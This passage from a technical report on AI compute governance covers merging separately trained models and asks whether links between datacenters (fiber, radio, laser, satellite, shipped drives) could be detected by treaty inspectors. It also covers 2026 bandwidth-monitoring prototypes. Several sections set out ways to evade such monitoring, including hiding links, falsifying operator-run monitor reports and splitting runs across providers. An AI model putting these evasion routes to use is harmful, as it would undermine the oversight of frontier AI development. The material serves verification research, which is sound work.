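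Zhu and colleagues also tested how little contact machines need during training for their models to be averaged successfully. In one experiment, they trained small image-recognition models on 32 machines, each with a different mix of data. In each round, a machine had a 20% chance of exchanging weights with one other machine. The individual models did poorly, but averaging all of them once at the end produced a much better one. In a similar test with no contact, the averaged model's accuracy was close to zero. Even rare contact can apparently keep models similar enough to average, at least for small vision models.

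### Training apart and merging once

Several methods merge the models only once, at the end of training, so a developer could replace a link with two shipments, one to deliver a starting model and one to bring back the trained result. Douillard and colleagues note that DiLoCo becomes such a method, known as souping, if it makes only one exchange and uses a plain outer optimizer. They call a single exchange at the end suboptimal.

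*Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) begins with a seed phase that trains one language model on mixed text. It then copies the model and trains each copy, called an expert, on a different kind of text, such as legal documents or scientific papers, with no communication between the copies. One can then keep all the experts and combine their predictions, or average their weights into a single model.

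The main experiments used eight experts and half of the training steps for the seed phase. With 1.3 billion parameters per expert, combining the experts' predictions gave a perplexity of 13.0 on the eight kinds of training text, against 14.2 for one model trained jointly for the same number of steps. But the experts have 10.4 billion parameters in total, and using all of them takes more computation than running one model.

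A plain average of the weights is closer to what two synchronizing sites would compute, and it was much worse than joint training:

| Size of each expert | Steps without contact | Perplexity of the plain average | Perplexity of joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 40,000 | 47.4 | 19.9 |
| 350 million | 16,000 | 19.9 | 16.3 |
| 750 million | 12,000 | 19.0 | 14.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 6,000 | 18.0 | 14.2 |

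A day of separate training is 8,640 steps, which falls between the last two rows, where the plain average had a perplexity 27% to 29% higher. Daily exchanges would probably raise perplexity by less than this, because training would continue after each merge and the sites could use similar data. Li and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the experts that best fit the text being processed. That lowered the perplexity at 1.3 billion parameters to 13.4, better than joint training, but it produces a different average for each kind of text instead of one general model.

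Without a seed phase, averaging failed, with perplexities in the thousands, even though all the experts had started from the same random weights. As with image models, copies merge only after some shared training, and how well they merge varies.

*Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues, 2024) combines separately trained experts into one mixture-of-experts model. The experts were three copies of Llama-2 7B, a fully pre-trained model with 7 billion parameters, each trained further on mathematics, code or Wikipedia. The mathematics expert trained alone for 48,000 steps and the code expert for 50,000. At 10 seconds per step, 50,000 steps would take nearly six days.

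Each layer of a language model contains an attention part, which relates words to each other, and a feedforward part, which processes each word separately. To merge the models, Sukhbaatar and colleagues kept all the feedforward parts as experts and averaged everything else. The original Llama-2 served as a fourth expert. They added a router, a small component that chooses two experts for each token, and then trained the whole model for another 80 billion tokens so that the parts would work together.

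The finished model averaged 47.9 on a range of benchmarks. A mixture of experts trained jointly on the same data averaged 46.3, and a single dense model averaged 44.5. Combining the same separate experts by Branch-Train-Merge gave an average of 43.4. The final joint training used 23% of the computation done after Llama-2's original training, and one site would have to do it alone. If two equal sites shared the other 77%, the whole job would take 23% longer than if both were busy throughout.

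*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of that final training. Its method is meant to let organizations contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each organization trains a new expert alongside a frozen copy of the same public model, so that every expert learns to work with that model. In a test with four experts, the average score was 46.7, or 47.8 after a short final training of the router on public data. The average fell to 38.8 when the experts did not learn to work with the public model.

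How *FlexOlmo* compares with joint training depends on whether data or computation is held constant. A jointly trained mixture of experts scored 51.5 with the same data and twice the computation, and 46.3 with the same computation and half the data. Each *FlexOlmo* expert trained for 50 billion tokens, or about 12,500 steps at the public model's batch size, so sites using this method can clearly train separately for more than a day.

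Single merges are also used in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pre-training. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) divides the training datasets into groups, trains one copy of the model on each group without communication, and averages the copies once, giving more weight to those that processed more tokens. Fine-tuning usually changes a model less than pre-training does, so averaging should be easier.

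### What separate training cannot replace

These results do not show that two sites could train one large model separately from scratch and merge it at the end, because in all three pre-training methods much of the training came before the experts were trained separately. The seed phase took half the training steps in the main Branch-Train-Merge experiments. The public model in *FlexOlmo* was trained on a trillion tokens, compared with 400 billion for all the experts together. Llama-2 had been trained on 2 trillion tokens before Sukhbaatar and colleagues added about half a trillion.

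If one site has to do the shared part alone, other sites can speed up only the rest. For n equal sites and a share s of the work that has to stay at one site, the training time relative to using a single site is

time = s + (1 − s) / n

When s is one half, two sites need 75% of the time one site would need and ten sites need 55%, so adding sites could never double the speed. When s is one tenth, ten sites need 19%. Li and colleagues found that combining the experts' predictions worked well with only 10% of the training in the seed phase, while averaging their weights worked best with 60% to 70%. A developer who already has a suitable model could use it as the seed and avoid the delay of the seed phase.

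The separate sites also need different kinds of data. In ordinary data parallelism, each site usually gets a random sample of the same mixture. When Li and colleagues divided the text at random, the combined predictions of eight models with 1.3 billion parameters had a perplexity of 18.9 across the test texts, compared with 16.3 for joint training and 14.6 for specialized experts. Li and colleagues suspect that models trained on random samples make similar mistakes, so combining them helps little.

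The merged model is therefore a collection of specialists that share a common base. It can be very good at the subjects its experts were trained on, but no expert benefits directly from the text the others were trained on. It is also larger than each expert, since merging two experts of one trillion parameters each with the Branch-Train-MiX method would produce a model with up to two trillion parameters. This may suit a company that wants to add skills to an existing model, but none of these experiments shows that rare merging can adequately replace regular synchronization for a company that wants the strongest possible general model from the combined computing power of its sites.

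### Transfer appliances and their decline

Companies have long shipped data because it was faster than sending it over slow connections. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, introduced its Snow devices in 2015. A customer received a rugged box of drives, filled it and sent it back, and AWS copied the contents into its datacenters. For very large transfers, AWS offered Snowmobile, a storage system on a truck.

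AWS has withdrawn nearly all of these services. Anirban Ghoshal reports that it retired the truck partly because business customers had come to prefer online transfers, which cost less. The next round of cuts left a 210 TB Snowball as the only model for offline transfers, according to Data Center Dynamics' *AWS to discontinue Snowcone edge appliance*. In November 2025 AWS closed that service to new customers as well, explaining that network bandwidth had increased enormously since 2015. AWS thus dropped the appliances because networks had improved, not because shipping had failed. A single drive now holds more than the last Snowball did, so a developer would hardly need a special appliance.

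For new customers, AWS now recommends online transfer, partner companies or its Data Transfer Terminals, which are rooms where customers can plug in their own drives and upload data over a fast connection. AWS (2026) lists ten locations, including Tokyo, Munich and Phoenix. ITPro's *AWS opens physical sites for fast data uploads* gives a price of $300 per hour for transfers within the United States and $500 per hour for transfers from the United States to the European Union. The terminals suit a company moving an archive into Amazon's cloud, but they would not help two AI sites avoid a limit on their connections, because the data would still have to travel over a network from the cloud to the other site.

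### The drives carried to Malaysia

AI developers have also carried drives themselves. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025 with 15 hard drives each. The drives held 80 TB of spreadsheets, images and video for training an AI model. The engineers' employer, which the article does not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian datacenter. American export rules made such chips hard to obtain in China.

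Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* gives a much larger total, 4.8 PB, because it takes the 80 TB to be the contents of each drive. The Journal's wording gives 80 TB for all the drives together, or about 1.3 TB each, which is an ordinary size for a portable drive, so the lower total is almost certainly right. The story relies on unnamed people familiar with the work. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

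The engineers chose to fly because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. Sending 80 terabytes in three months requires about 80 Mbit/s, so their connection must have been slow by datacenter standards. Before the trip, the company spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program, because large changes would be difficult once the data had left China. By June the engineers had returned with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

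Shipping drives is more practical for moving a dataset once than for synchronizing weights repeatedly. All the rented servers were in one datacenter, so training needed no link to China. A dataset does not go out of date in transit, so a flight delayed by a week would have postponed training by a week but produced the same model. In the reference case, an update that arrives a week late is 60,480 steps old. Daily synchronization between two sites would take 90 deliveries in each direction over a 90-day run, and each border crossing could bring delays or a customs inspection of the drives.

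The trip more closely resembles training methods that merge models only once. A company could carry a seed model and data to a distant site, train an expert there for weeks, and bring back the weights to merge with others. At 16 bits per weight, a trillion-parameter expert would take up 2 TB, more than the engineers brought back from Malaysia but less than 1% of one large drive's capacity.

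## What an inspector could observe of each medium

The effect of a cap on fiber depends partly on whether inspectors would notice the substitutes. Inspectors can look for the equipment and try to detect the signal with a sensor or, for shipped drives, watch for the journeys. They can also check whether regulators, landlords or network operators have records of the link, and whether the traffic has a pattern that identifies it as training. Researchers have tested some of these methods on fiber and radio. For lasers, satellites and shipped drives, most conclusions about what inspectors could observe are inferences from how the equipment works.

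### Fiber

Laying a long-distance cable takes permits, machinery and months of digging, all of which an inspector can see. But a developer who leases strands in an existing cable does not have to dig. The light stays inside the glass, so measuring the traffic requires access to the cable or to the equipment at its ends.

Records are therefore the best way to find a fiber link from the outside. In *InterTubes*, Durairajan, Barford and colleagues (2015) reconstructed the US long-distance fiber network from public documents. They took exact cable routes from the maps of nine companies and checked them against right-of-way filings, environmental impact statements and lease agreements. For eleven more companies, whose maps lacked exact routes, they worked out the routes from the same kinds of records. One government filing, for example, showed that at least five companies shared a route between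 Los Angeles and San Francisco.

The finished map has 542 conduits, which are tubes or trenches that can hold the cables of several companies. The eleven companies in the second group used 347 conduits, and all but 30 of these were already on the map. This suggests the map contains most of the routes large companies use, although Durairajan and colleagues call it incomplete. The map covers only links that are at least 30 miles (48 km) long, connect larger cities, or serve two or more companies, so a short private cable between two datacenters could be missing.

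A map of conduits does not show who uses which strand, so an inspector would also need the leases. Some are public, including one that shows that the cable company Cox uses another firm's fiber between two cities in Florida. If a customer leases a wavelength, the cable's owner usually runs the equipment and can measure how much data it carries. If the customer leases an unused ("dark") strand and connects its own equipment, the owner knows where the strand begins and ends but not how much data it carries. An inspector with the legal power to demand leases could list every strand that ends at an AI site and then meter each one there.

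### Radio

The dishes in a radio chain need a clear line of sight to each other, so they are visible. A 100 km route has between 3 and 21 stations, depending on the frequency, and the direction of each dish shows an inspector where to look for the next. But phone companies use the same kind of equipment, so a dish on a tower proves little by itself.

Spectrum licenses can narrow an inspector's search for microwave links. Operators of licensed links in the United States must register them with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which publishes the towers' coordinates and altitudes, the frequencies, and each license's start and end dates. *A Bird's Eye View of the World's Fastest Networks* (Bhattacherjee, Aqeel et al., 2020) used these records to reconstruct financial traders' radio networks between Chicago and New Jersey.

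A search for suitable licenses within 10 km of the Chicago exchange's datacenter found 57 license holders. Those with fewer than 11 filings were excluded, because a 1,100 km route with so few towers would need hops of more than 100 km. That left 29. Joining the remaining links end to end produced nine complete networks, most with 22 to 33 towers. The filings also allowed each network to be reconstructed as it had been on any earlier date.

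An inspector could run the same search around an AI datacenter, but the number of filings would be less useful because a 100 km route at 11 GHz can take just two hops, which need very few licenses. A better clue would be an unusually large amount of spectrum licensed to one user.

The method has two main limitations, according to Bhattacherjee and colleagues. It misses links in unlicensed bands, and some companies file under other names or split a network among several license holders. There was little public information about three of the prominent license holders between Chicago and New Jersey. An inspector might therefore find a chain of towers well before learning who controls it.

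The radio signal is also detectable. The 80 GHz link with a 5 km hop transmits 20 milliwatts per polarization. If its dish leaks as much power to the side as an antenna with no gain would send there, an inspector 1 km to the side with a half-meter dish would receive about −68 dBm, some 5 dB above the receiver's noise. A good dish leaks less, so this estimate is optimistic for the inspector. Detection is much easier in line with the beam, where the signal 10 km beyond the far station is still about 26 dB above the noise if no hill or building is in the way.

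By measuring the radio signal, an inspector could detect the link and roughly estimate its capacity from the width of its channel. To find out how much data the link carries, the inspector would have to decode the signal, because fixed radio links usually transmit all the time and fill the gaps with dummy data.

Shaikhanov, Badran and colleagues (2024) showed in *MetaFly* that a third party can intercept even a very narrow beam. They placed a thin patterned sheet, light enough for a drone to carry, in the path of a 130 GHz link. The sheet let most of the signal through and diverted a small part to a second receiver about 22 degrees to the side. In a large indoor hall, with 10 meters between transmitter and receiver, the diverted signal was about 15 dB above the noise. In tests that included rooftops in a large city, the eavesdropper read the data almost without errors, with little effect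 on the legitimate link.

Shaikhanov and colleagues tested an unencrypted link over 10 meters, far less than the kilometers between two towers. Tilting the sheet by 2 degrees in the most sensitive direction caused a loss of as much as 5 dB. They would have expected to learn only side information from an encrypted link. The experiment is good evidence that narrow beams are not private, but an inspector with legal access to the stations would get better data by installing a meter.

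### Lasers through the air

Laser terminals are much smaller than radio towers, and those in NICT's Tokyo trial weighed less than 30 kg each. A person on the same roof would see one, but a satellite image probably would not show it clearly enough to identify. A 100 km route would be easier to find because it would need about 15 stations, if each hop were as long as the one in Tokyo, and every station would need power and a clear line of sight.

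The infrared light is invisible to the eye and to ordinary cameras. Most of the beam misses the receiving telescope but lands within about a quarter of a meter of it, so an inspector would almost have to stand beside the terminal to catch the light.

Air scatters some of the light out of a laser beam. In slight haze (10 km visibility), the beam loses about a tenth of its light per kilometer. Suppose an inspector stands 100 meters to the side of a 100-milliwatt beam and aims a 10 cm telescope at a 10-meter stretch of it. If the light scattered evenly in all directions, the telescope would collect about 50 million photons per second. Haze scatters most of the light forward, so the true number would be several times lower. That should still be enough for a sensitive infrared detector at night, but only if the inspector already knows roughly where the beam is. Detecting the light would show that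 a link exists, but would probably reveal nothing about the data.

Third parties have fewer records of lasers than of radio links, because spectrum licenses generally don't cover light and so there is no equivalent of the FCC's license files. However, the owners of the roofs and towers have leases, and someone has to install and maintain the terminals. Few companies make terminals that can send data at high rates over several kilometers, so their sales records would be a good place to start. A treaty could require manufacturers to report sales, as some proposals do for AI chips.

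### Satellites

A site that sent 4 Gbit/s through household satellite terminals would need about 193 of them, and that many dishes would be easy to see from the air or a nearby road. But a single community gateway can carry the same traffic. Remote towns use such gateways for ordinary internet service, so an inspector who found one at an AI site would still have to ask what it was for.

Sensing the signal would add little. A download beam covers a cell about 20 km across, and anyone in that cell with a suitable antenna can receive it. But the beam serves many customers and the data are encrypted, so an inspector could tell that the beam is busy but not whose data it carries. The upload signal is easier to attribute because it comes from the site, though an inspector would have to be close to the antenna or above it to receive it.

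The satellite operator has nearly all the information an inspector would want. To point a beam at a terminal, it has to know roughly where the terminal is, and it normally measures how much each customer sends. A site using 4 Gbit/s in each direction sends 43 TB a day and receives the same amount. For a gateway, the operator would also have a contract and a record of monthly bills of about $300,000 at Starlink's list price. To connect two sites directly through space, it would have to set up the route between them.

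Only a handful of companies could provide such a link, so a government would have few to ask. Whether it got an answer would depend on where the operator is based and whether that country takes part in the agreement. An inspector whose country had no authority over the operator would have to rely on what is visible at the site.

### Shipped drives

Drives are the hardest equipment to recognize, because a datacenter contains thousands of them and one that holds an update looks like the rest. Checking every drive that enters or leaves is more practical than searching the whole site, which would be slow. Inspectors at the gate could record serial numbers and compare them with an inventory if the operator accepts such checks and the site has few exits.

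The journeys are easier to notice than the storage drives. If two sites 100 km apart exchanged updates by van in a two-hour cycle, each site would receive a delivery every two hours, day and night, or 2,160 deliveries in total over a 90-day training run. Datacenters receive many other deliveries, but few run between the same two places on such a schedule. Daily flights in each direction would require only 180 shipments, though each would pass through an airport and perhaps customs.

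Customs officers can open a case, ask what a drive contains and hold the drive for days. Even if they found nothing, the delay could disrupt synchronization. Couriers, guards and technicians can also report what they see. The public learned about the drives flown to Malaysia in 2025 because people who knew of the work told a newspaper.

### Can traffic be recognized as training?

Encryption hides the contents of messages but not the amount, direction or timing of the data sent. Two studies tested how much these traffic patterns reveal about federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and exchange updates through a server. Federated learning is similar to low-communication training, but the models are far smaller.

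In *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish two types of neural network from packet sizes, directions and timing. Convolutional networks, which mostly process images, sent larger packets of more uniform size. Recurrent networks, which process sequences, sent theirs at more regular intervals. On 23 test recordings, one classifier made no mistakes and two others made one each. Some recordings included web browsing as background noise, but all the traffic ran inside a single computer.

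Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, repeated the idea over Wi-Fi with three different computers. They recorded encrypted traffic at the access point and cut it into windows of 250 to 300 seconds. The classifier's F1 score was over 98% when all the models were of known types and up to 91% when unknown types were included. F1 combines how often an identification is correct with the share of real cases found.

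Both results show that encrypted training traffic has recognizable patterns. But the classifiers had to tell one kind of training from another, while an inspector would have to tell training from backups, copied databases and customer traffic. Shuvo and colleagues also assumed that each device trained one model at a time. In the reference case, sites exchange updates every 1,000 seconds, so a 300-second window could fall between exchanges.

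An inspector with a meter on the link would have more information than these studies used. The original DiLoCo produces regular bursts of traffic, whose size gives a rough estimate of the model's size. Newer versions may not produce bursts, but each of two sites still sends about as much as it receives, for weeks. Customer traffic usually rises and falls over the day, and backups mostly go one way. A large, balanced flow between two AI sites would therefore justify questions, though it would not prove that they were training a model.

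| Medium | Visible equipment | Signal or movement | Third-party records | Recognizing training | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiber | Construction of new cables; leased strands are already underground | Only with access to the cable or its ends | Permits, route maps, leases | Amount and timing of data, from a meter | Mapping study; the rest is inference |
| Radio | Dishes and towers, among many similar ones | Detectable nearby and in line with the beam | Spectrum licenses, tower leases | Possible if the inspector can decode or meter the link | License and interception studies |
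| Ground laser | Small terminals on roofs | Faint scattered light | Roof leases, manufacturers' sales | Only with a meter at a terminal | Inference |
| Satellite | One gateway, or about 193 household dishes | Detectable, but hard to link to one customer | Operator's logs, terminal locations, bills | Amount and timing of data, from the operator | Inference |
| Shipped drives | Hard to tell from other drives | Repeated journeys | Gate logs, couriers, customs | Only by examining a drive | Inference |

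### Measuring data before it leaves the site

An inspector who measures data at the chips or at the edge of the site does not need a separate method for each medium, because an update has to leave the chips that computed it before it can be sent by fiber, radio, laser or satellite, or shipped on a drive.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) compares places where inspectors could install network taps, which are devices that copy passing data. A tap between a chip and its memory or between neighboring chips would capture the most data but would be very difficult to add. Taps on network cards and switches are easier to add but capture less. The paper sketches a protocol in which taps save random samples of the data going into and out of the chips, and the inspector checks whether the samples match the programs the operator says it ran.

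The position of the tap also determines which traffic it can miss. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note on the blog nacicankaya, distinguishes traffic between the datacenter and the outside world from traffic among the servers inside. Traffic to and from the outside crosses every level of the network that carries it, while traffic among servers can stay at a low level and never reach a tap higher up. This helps with monitoring a link cap, because updates sent over a link to another site have to go outside. But a server inside the site writes the data to a drive before it is shipped, so a meter at the outer gateway would miss that transfer, while a tap between the chips and the storage would detect it.

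*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would record all traffic into and out of a datacenter. For each piece of data, the device would save the time and a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the data changes. The inspector could later ask the operator to show that its declared work matches the recorded traffic. Any data the operator could not account for would be a sign of undeclared computing.

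The device would work the same way whether the data continued by fiber or by satellite. But it is still a schematic design, and it does not settle which kinds of work an agreement should allow. All data leaving the site would also have to pass through it. The protocol in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise requires inspectors to check that no significant amount of data leaves through other channels. Inspectors would therefore still have to look for antennas, telescopes and unexplained cables at the sites, but they would not have to search hundreds of kilometers of possible routes.

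A simpler option is to limit the data rate without recording the data. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), such limits should make large training runs perhaps 100 times slower. Enforcing them would take random inspections, security cameras and checks on the supply of network cables. The paper also suggests a switch that would occasionally allow fast connections, for example every 48 hours, so that operators could load new models. With 10-second training steps, 48 hours is 17,280 steps, more than eight times the longest interval between synchronizations in the published DiLoCo experiments. The exception would be about as useful for synchronization as shipping a drive every two days.

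### The 2026 prototype

In July 2026 MIRI's technical governance team published a prototype that tests the simpler option. Sarbakysh and Moskvin connected two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 GPUs, by a 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link. Every 15 seconds, a small program on each server reported the amount of data the server had sent and received. The reports went to a database that raised an alarm when traffic exceeded a threshold.

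They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way, and then with DiLoCo, exchanging every 500 steps. For comparison, they also used finished models to answer questions and generate images and video.

| Activity | Traffic between the nodes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | about 2 GB/s continuously, over 10 TB in total |
| DiLoCo, exchange every 500 steps | spikes of 0.15–0.20 GB/s, about 100 GB in total |
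| Answering questions in text | about 10 kB/s |
| Generating images | peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| Proposed alarm threshold | 1 MB/s |

DiLoCo cut the total traffic by a factor of about 100, but each spike was at least 150 times the threshold and 15,000 times the average for text, so it set off the alarm. A second rule, which limits the total to 2 GB per hour, covers bursts too short for a monitor that takes a reading every 15 seconds. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeded the threshold, but this happens rarely and moves data in only one direction, so inspectors could make an exception for it.

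Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge serious limits. The monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, so an operator could easily falsify its reports, and it covered only the main network card and the connections inside each node. The experiment used four GPUs and small models, whereas production systems divide a model among dozens of GPUs, which need to exchange more data. The DiLoCo run must also have been short. One update for 8 billion parameters takes up 16 or 32 GB, depending on precision, so 100 GB is only three to six transfers. They did not test DiLoCo with compressed updates or small fragments, and they leave reinforcement learning to later work.

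For a link cap, the prototype's most important limitation is that it measured links inside a cluster rather than between sites. The difference in traffic between training and inference may largely disappear at the edge of a large site, where all the customers' traffic adds up. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a GPU answering questions produces at most about 10,000 tokens per second, or 20 kB/s. A site with 100,000 GPUs would then send its customers up to 2 GB/s, or 16 Gbit/s, which is four times the 4 Gbit/s that the reference case needs for 4-bit updates.

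An inspector at the site boundary would therefore have to consider where the data go as well as how much is sent, because answers go to many customers while updates go to one or a few other AI sites. A limit of 1 MB/s on all traffic between two such sites would hardly affect customers, but one 4-bit exchange would take almost six days. With the 146-fold compression reported for Covenant-72B, an exchange would still take about 7.6 hours, or about 2,750 training steps. Regular synchronization would then be outside the tested range in both cases, though not by much with compression. The limit would also have to cover traffic relayed through other companies' computers.

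### The dispute over detection

Researchers disagree about how much harder distributed training makes it to find out who is training a large model. Kryś and colleagues think it weakens detection. They are concerned, among other things, about compute structuring, in which a developer divides a run among several cloud providers. Inspectors might detect such a run from how much data a group of chips exchanges and with which internet addresses, but this would be difficult unless the providers share information, because each sees only its own part. They also expect that developers could mask some communication patterns, and they consider work on identifying customers and monitoring workloads too slow.

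Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can regulate AI through its chips, told Transformer that such fears are exaggerated. They point out that only about a dozen companies own datacenters that could train a frontier model, even with several sites combined, and governments could track these companies' chip purchases. Cloud providers already collect data on their customers' network traffic, so a program for sharing it could reveal a training run split among several providers. Heim and Pilz also argue that the sites would need huge amounts of fiber, and that the construction work would be easy to track.

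The argument about fiber is the weakest of these because it assumes ordinary training, whereas an existing cable or a satellite gateway could carry low-communication training without any digging. The arguments about chips and owners are stronger. Two sites need the same number of chips whether they exchange updates by fiber, laser or van, and hiding the link does not hide a datacenter that draws hundreds of megawatts. Transformer adds that reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges, which could make large sites and large fiber projects less necessary.

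The two sides disagree less about cloud providers than they appear to. Kryś and colleagues say detection will be difficult without shared information, and Heim and Pilz say sharing would make it feasible. In this case, detection depends more on whether governments set up a program for sharing information than on any property of the links.

MIRI has examined a harder case, in which a developer secretly spreads chips over many small locations. Its proposed international agreement would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), MIRI acknowledges that many smaller clusters could together train a forbidden model, and now proposes registering clusters with more than 1,280 GB of fast chip memory as well. It estimates that this would nearly double the cost of such a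 secret run and force the developer to use five times as many locations.

The other countermeasures in the proposal do not depend on finding a link. Governments would locate most existing AI chips when the agreement began and then track them, which would leave few for secret use. Researchers who reported violations would receive rewards and legal protection. MIRI expects that a secret network would need tens of thousands of locations, each visited by technicians, and that someone would probably talk. The United States and China could also demand inspections, at random or where they suspected a violation, and evidence at one location might lead inspectors to the rest. Rahman (2026) likewise rates bandwidth caps and traffic monitoring as weak countermeasures and chip tracking as a strong one in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

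MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such a network could stay secret. That judgment assumes an agreement that both countries enforce, and no such agreement exists. The argument that witnesses would expose the network is also weaker for two large sites, because far fewer locations are involved. But two large datacenters would exceed the registration threshold many times over, so inspectors would know where they are and could ask to enter.

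The proposal's text also shows why data rate alone is a poor test. It treats chips in different places as one cluster if the total bandwidth between them exceeds 25 Gbit/s, but two sites in the reference case need only 4 to 17 Gbit/s, whatever the medium. A separate clause covers chips "networked to perform workloads together", however slow the connection. To apply it, an inspector would have to establish what the chips at both sites are computing, which requires access to the sites or to the operator's records.
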